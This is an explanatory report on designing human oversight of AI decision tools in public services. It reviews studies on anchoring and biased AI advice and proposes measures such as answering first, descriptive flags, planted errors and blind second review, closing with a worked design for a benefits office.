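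This could be a serious problem with a good tool. If the AI had been wrong in only 5% of cases and people had behaved the same way, overall accuracy would have been about 65% with the extra effort and 69% without it. These figures are based on rounded averages, so the gap is uncertain, but it is a reason to test the measure at the error rate the agency expects.

Participants also rated these designs as more complex and tended to prefer the versions in which they were worse at catching the AI's mistakes. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy mental effort. The three measures did not differ clearly, so the experiment is not good evidence for answering first in particular.

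*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested only the order of the human and AI judgements, on a task closer to government work. In the study, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Half saw an AI assessment before giving their own judgement and half saw it afterwards. In the third case, the AI contradicted the witnesses.

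In that case, 66% of those who had not yet seen the AI's assessment judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. This shows how much harm wrong advice can do, but not that answering first prevents it. Once the first group had seen the advice and could confirm or change their answers, only 43% were correct, compared with 34% of those who had seen the advice first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Few people in either group adopted the AI's verdict outright (25 of the 150), while 67 chose "medium", perhaps as a compromise between the witnesses' accounts and the AI's assessment.

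Seeing the AI's advice first helped when the advice was correct. In the two cases where it was, 63% of those who saw the advice first got both right, compared with 35% of those who judged unaided.

Other evidence is mixed. Agudo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who made predictions both before and after seeing the algorithm's prediction were the most accurate. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three measures of this kind did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

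A first judgement may therefore be more useful as a record than as protection. The agency can see what the reviewer thought before the tool had any influence, and can send a disagreement to a second person instead of back to the first, who may just choose a midpoint between their own view and the tool's. The main drawback is the time the reviewer needs to work through the case before getting any advice.

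### Describing a concern instead of recommending an action

A simpler measure is to change how the AI words its advice. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When it gave descriptive flags instead of recommendations, their decisions stayed unbiased.

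LOTI's *5 design hacks for AI-enabled public services* compares two AI outputs for a social worker. The bad one gives a risk score of 9.2 and some matched keywords. The better one cites a new mental health diagnosis and recent money problems from the notes, and prompts the social worker to consider whether the concern matches their own assessment.

The experiment with emergency calls was large and included professionals, but participants responded online to imaginary cases. A flag may also have less influence than a recommendation when the tool is right, so an agency should compare the two on cases where the tool is right and cases where it is wrong.

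### Sending reviewers to uncertain cases

People who have to check everything an AI system produces may check it poorly. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three people checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they could concentrate on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops recorded participants' preferences but not how many errors they caught.

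Some tools can give each output a confidence score, which lets an agency send reviewers the least certain outputs first. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and 35 of those errors are among the 200 recommendations with the lowest scores. A reviewer who had four minutes for each of the 1,000 cases could instead spend 20 minutes on each of the 200. Errors would make up 17.5% of the cases reviewed instead of 5%, which should help the reviewer catch them, because people tend to miss rare things.

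The other 15 errors would go through unchecked. A tool can also report high confidence in a wrong answer, like the payroll system that misreads four-weekly wages in the same way every time. And if nobody looks at the other 800 cases, those decisions may legally count as solely automated. It is safer to give a longer review to the uncertain cases and to a random sample of the confident ones. No published government trial appears to count the errors caught this way.

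### Planting known errors

Airport X-ray machines can insert a fake image of a gun or bomb into the picture of a real bag. When screeners spot it, they press a button, and the machine then shows that the threat was not real. This measures how many threats screeners catch and gives them practice at spotting threats they would otherwise rarely see.

A benefits office could do the same with closed claims. It would copy a claim whose correct outcome it knows, put a fault in the tool's output and add the copy to a clerk's queue. The software would stop the decision from affecting anyone and tell the clerk about the fault afterwards. The office needs to know what share of faults clerks catch, among other things, to work out whether review reduces errors, and ordinary records don't contain that figure.

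In laboratory experiments published in 2007, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching simulated luggage X-rays missed many more targets when targets were rare. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again. Looking for a knife in a picture is very different from reading a benefit claim, so the method needs testing in casework.

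Planted errors can be used to judge the review process, but each clerk sees too few of them for a reliable individual score. If clerks together catch 60 of 100, the office knows their overall catch rate to within about ten percentage points. If one clerk catches six of ten, that clerk's real rate could be anywhere from about 25% to nearly 90%.

Planted errors take up working time, and staff may see them as traps. Such errors can also make reviewers too suspicious, since more frequent targets led to more false alarms in the image-labelling experiments. Planted errors only test for faults that somebody has thought of, so the office also has to look for unexpected ones in real cases.

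### Reviewing a sample blind

In a blind second review, another person decides a case from the original records without seeing the tool's output or the first decision. A second reviewer who saw them might repeat the first reviewer's mistake because of the anchoring that Agudo and colleagues found.

The sample has to include cases where the first reviewer agreed with the tool, and it has to be large enough. If the second reviewer finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases, the real error rate could still be as high as 1%.

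This method requires someone to redo each sampled case in full. Two competent people will disagree on some matters of judgement, such as whether a family's hardship justifies waiving a debt, so a third person has to work out which differences are errors. The method is a sound way to measure errors, but it reduces them only if somebody acts on the results.

### Time and authority to disagree

LOTI's article describes a hypothetical social worker whose AI system has wrongly marked a family's case as urgent. The social worker sees the mistake, but only a manager can reverse it, and the manager is in meetings all afternoon. Meanwhile, an investigator phones the family. Better software would not have solved this, because the social worker had already found the error.

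An agency can give reviewers authority by letting them reverse an output themselves and by requiring no more paperwork to disagree than to agree. To give them enough time, it has to count the time spent checking when it sets caseloads. One manager in the French trial told DITP that the assistant saved no time overall because managers had to approve everything.

The evidence for protected time is indirect, and the best of it is still the finding that Dutch nurses used more workarounds on busy shifts. But every other measure here depends on staff having enough time.

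### One design for a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office has 12 clerks and a tool that compares housing-benefit claims with payroll records. The tool picks out 1,000 cases a month for a decision. Each case takes 20 minutes without the tool and 12 minutes with it. Nobody has tested the following combination of measures, and a real office would need to use its own figures.

Before buying the tool, the office watches clerks at work and learns that they spend most of their time collecting payslips and finding out which dates each one covers. It therefore asks for a tool that puts the payslips, pay dates and declared income on one page, with links to the original records. It tests a prototype on closed claims, including some from people paid every four weeks, and signs a contract that it can end after the pilot.

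The clerk reads the page and records a decision to keep, change or stop the benefit. The tool shows its finding only after that, as a flag that income in May was above the limit. The clerk's decision takes effect if it fits the finding. Otherwise, a second clerk decides the case blind, and payments continue until then. The first clerk doesn't have to write a justification, but managers must give a written reason to overturn the second clerk's decision.

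About 75 cases a month go to a second clerk because of such disagreements. The office also randomly selects another 75 cases where the clerk and tool agreed and sends them through the same blind review. It does not stop any benefit in that sample until the review is finished. It also plants 40 closed claims a month among the clerks' cases, each with a fault in the tool's page, such as a payslip counted twice, that a clerk can find by opening the original record.

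| Use of time | Hours a month |
|---|---|
| Saving of 8 minutes on each of 1,000 cases | 133 |
| 40 planted faults, at 12 minutes each | −8 |
| 150 blind second decisions, at 20 minutes each | −50 |
| A quality officer's rulings on 15 disputed cases, at 20 minutes each | −5 |
| Reading logs and answering staff reports | −10 |
| **Saving left** | **60** |

The checks use up more than half of the 133 hours saved, so the office can add at most 60 hours of casework. A manager who had already promised the finance department all 133 hours would have to cancel the checks or overload the clerks.

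A quality officer who does not report to the benefits manager reads the logs each month. The head of the agency and a panel of claimants get the results every quarter, and the head of the agency can stop the tool.

| What the office logs | Who reads it | What happens if the result is bad |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's first decision, the tool's finding and the final decision | Quality officer | If second clerks nearly always side with the first clerk, the office removes the finding and keeps the page of evidence |
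| Planted faults caught | Quality officer; each clerk sees their own results; managers see only the office total | If clerks catch fewer than half in a quarter, the office stops using the tool until it has fixed the page or the review |
| Errors in the random sample | Quality officer and head of the agency | If wrongful stops exceed a limit set before launch, based on the error rate without the tool, the agency withdraws it |
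| Faults found in real cases and successful appeals | Quality officer and supplier | After three cases with the same fault, the office suspends the tool for that kind of claim the same day and rechecks earlier decisions |
| Time needed for each case and time available | Benefits manager and a staff representative | The manager cuts caseloads if the checks don't fit |

With 120 planted faults a quarter, the office would know its catch rate to within about nine percentage points. The random sample would contain 225 cases a quarter. Even if none of them contained errors, the true error rate among cases where clerk and tool agreed could be as high as 1.3%, so a small office might need to pool results with neighbouring offices to detect rarer problems.

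The clerks also have an approved assistant for letters and summaries, and they may use public chatbots for material that is already public. The office counts visits to outside AI websites as a monthly total, without names. If the total rises, a researcher asks the clerks what the approved assistant can't do.

Clerks in the office report workarounds on a short form, stating what they were trying to do, what got in the way and what they did instead. The form goes to the service's designer, not the clerk's manager. A written rule protects anyone who reports their own workaround from discipline, except in cases of fraud, favouritism or deliberate harm. If a clerk has put a claimant's details into an outside chatbot, the office still has to deal with the privacy breach and may have to tell the claimant, but the clerk is still protected if they report it promptly.

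American aviation has a similar arrangement. Pilots can send confidential safety reports to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. NASA is not the regulator, which helps pilots trust the promise. A benefits office could copy this by having another public body receive the forms.

The service designer replies within two weeks and either removes the obstacle, makes the workaround official or explains why it has to stop. For example, a clerk might report entering four-weekly wages as "monthly" because the form has no other option. The office would add a four-weekly option, correct the earlier entries and check whether the tool had stopped anyone's benefit because of the errors.
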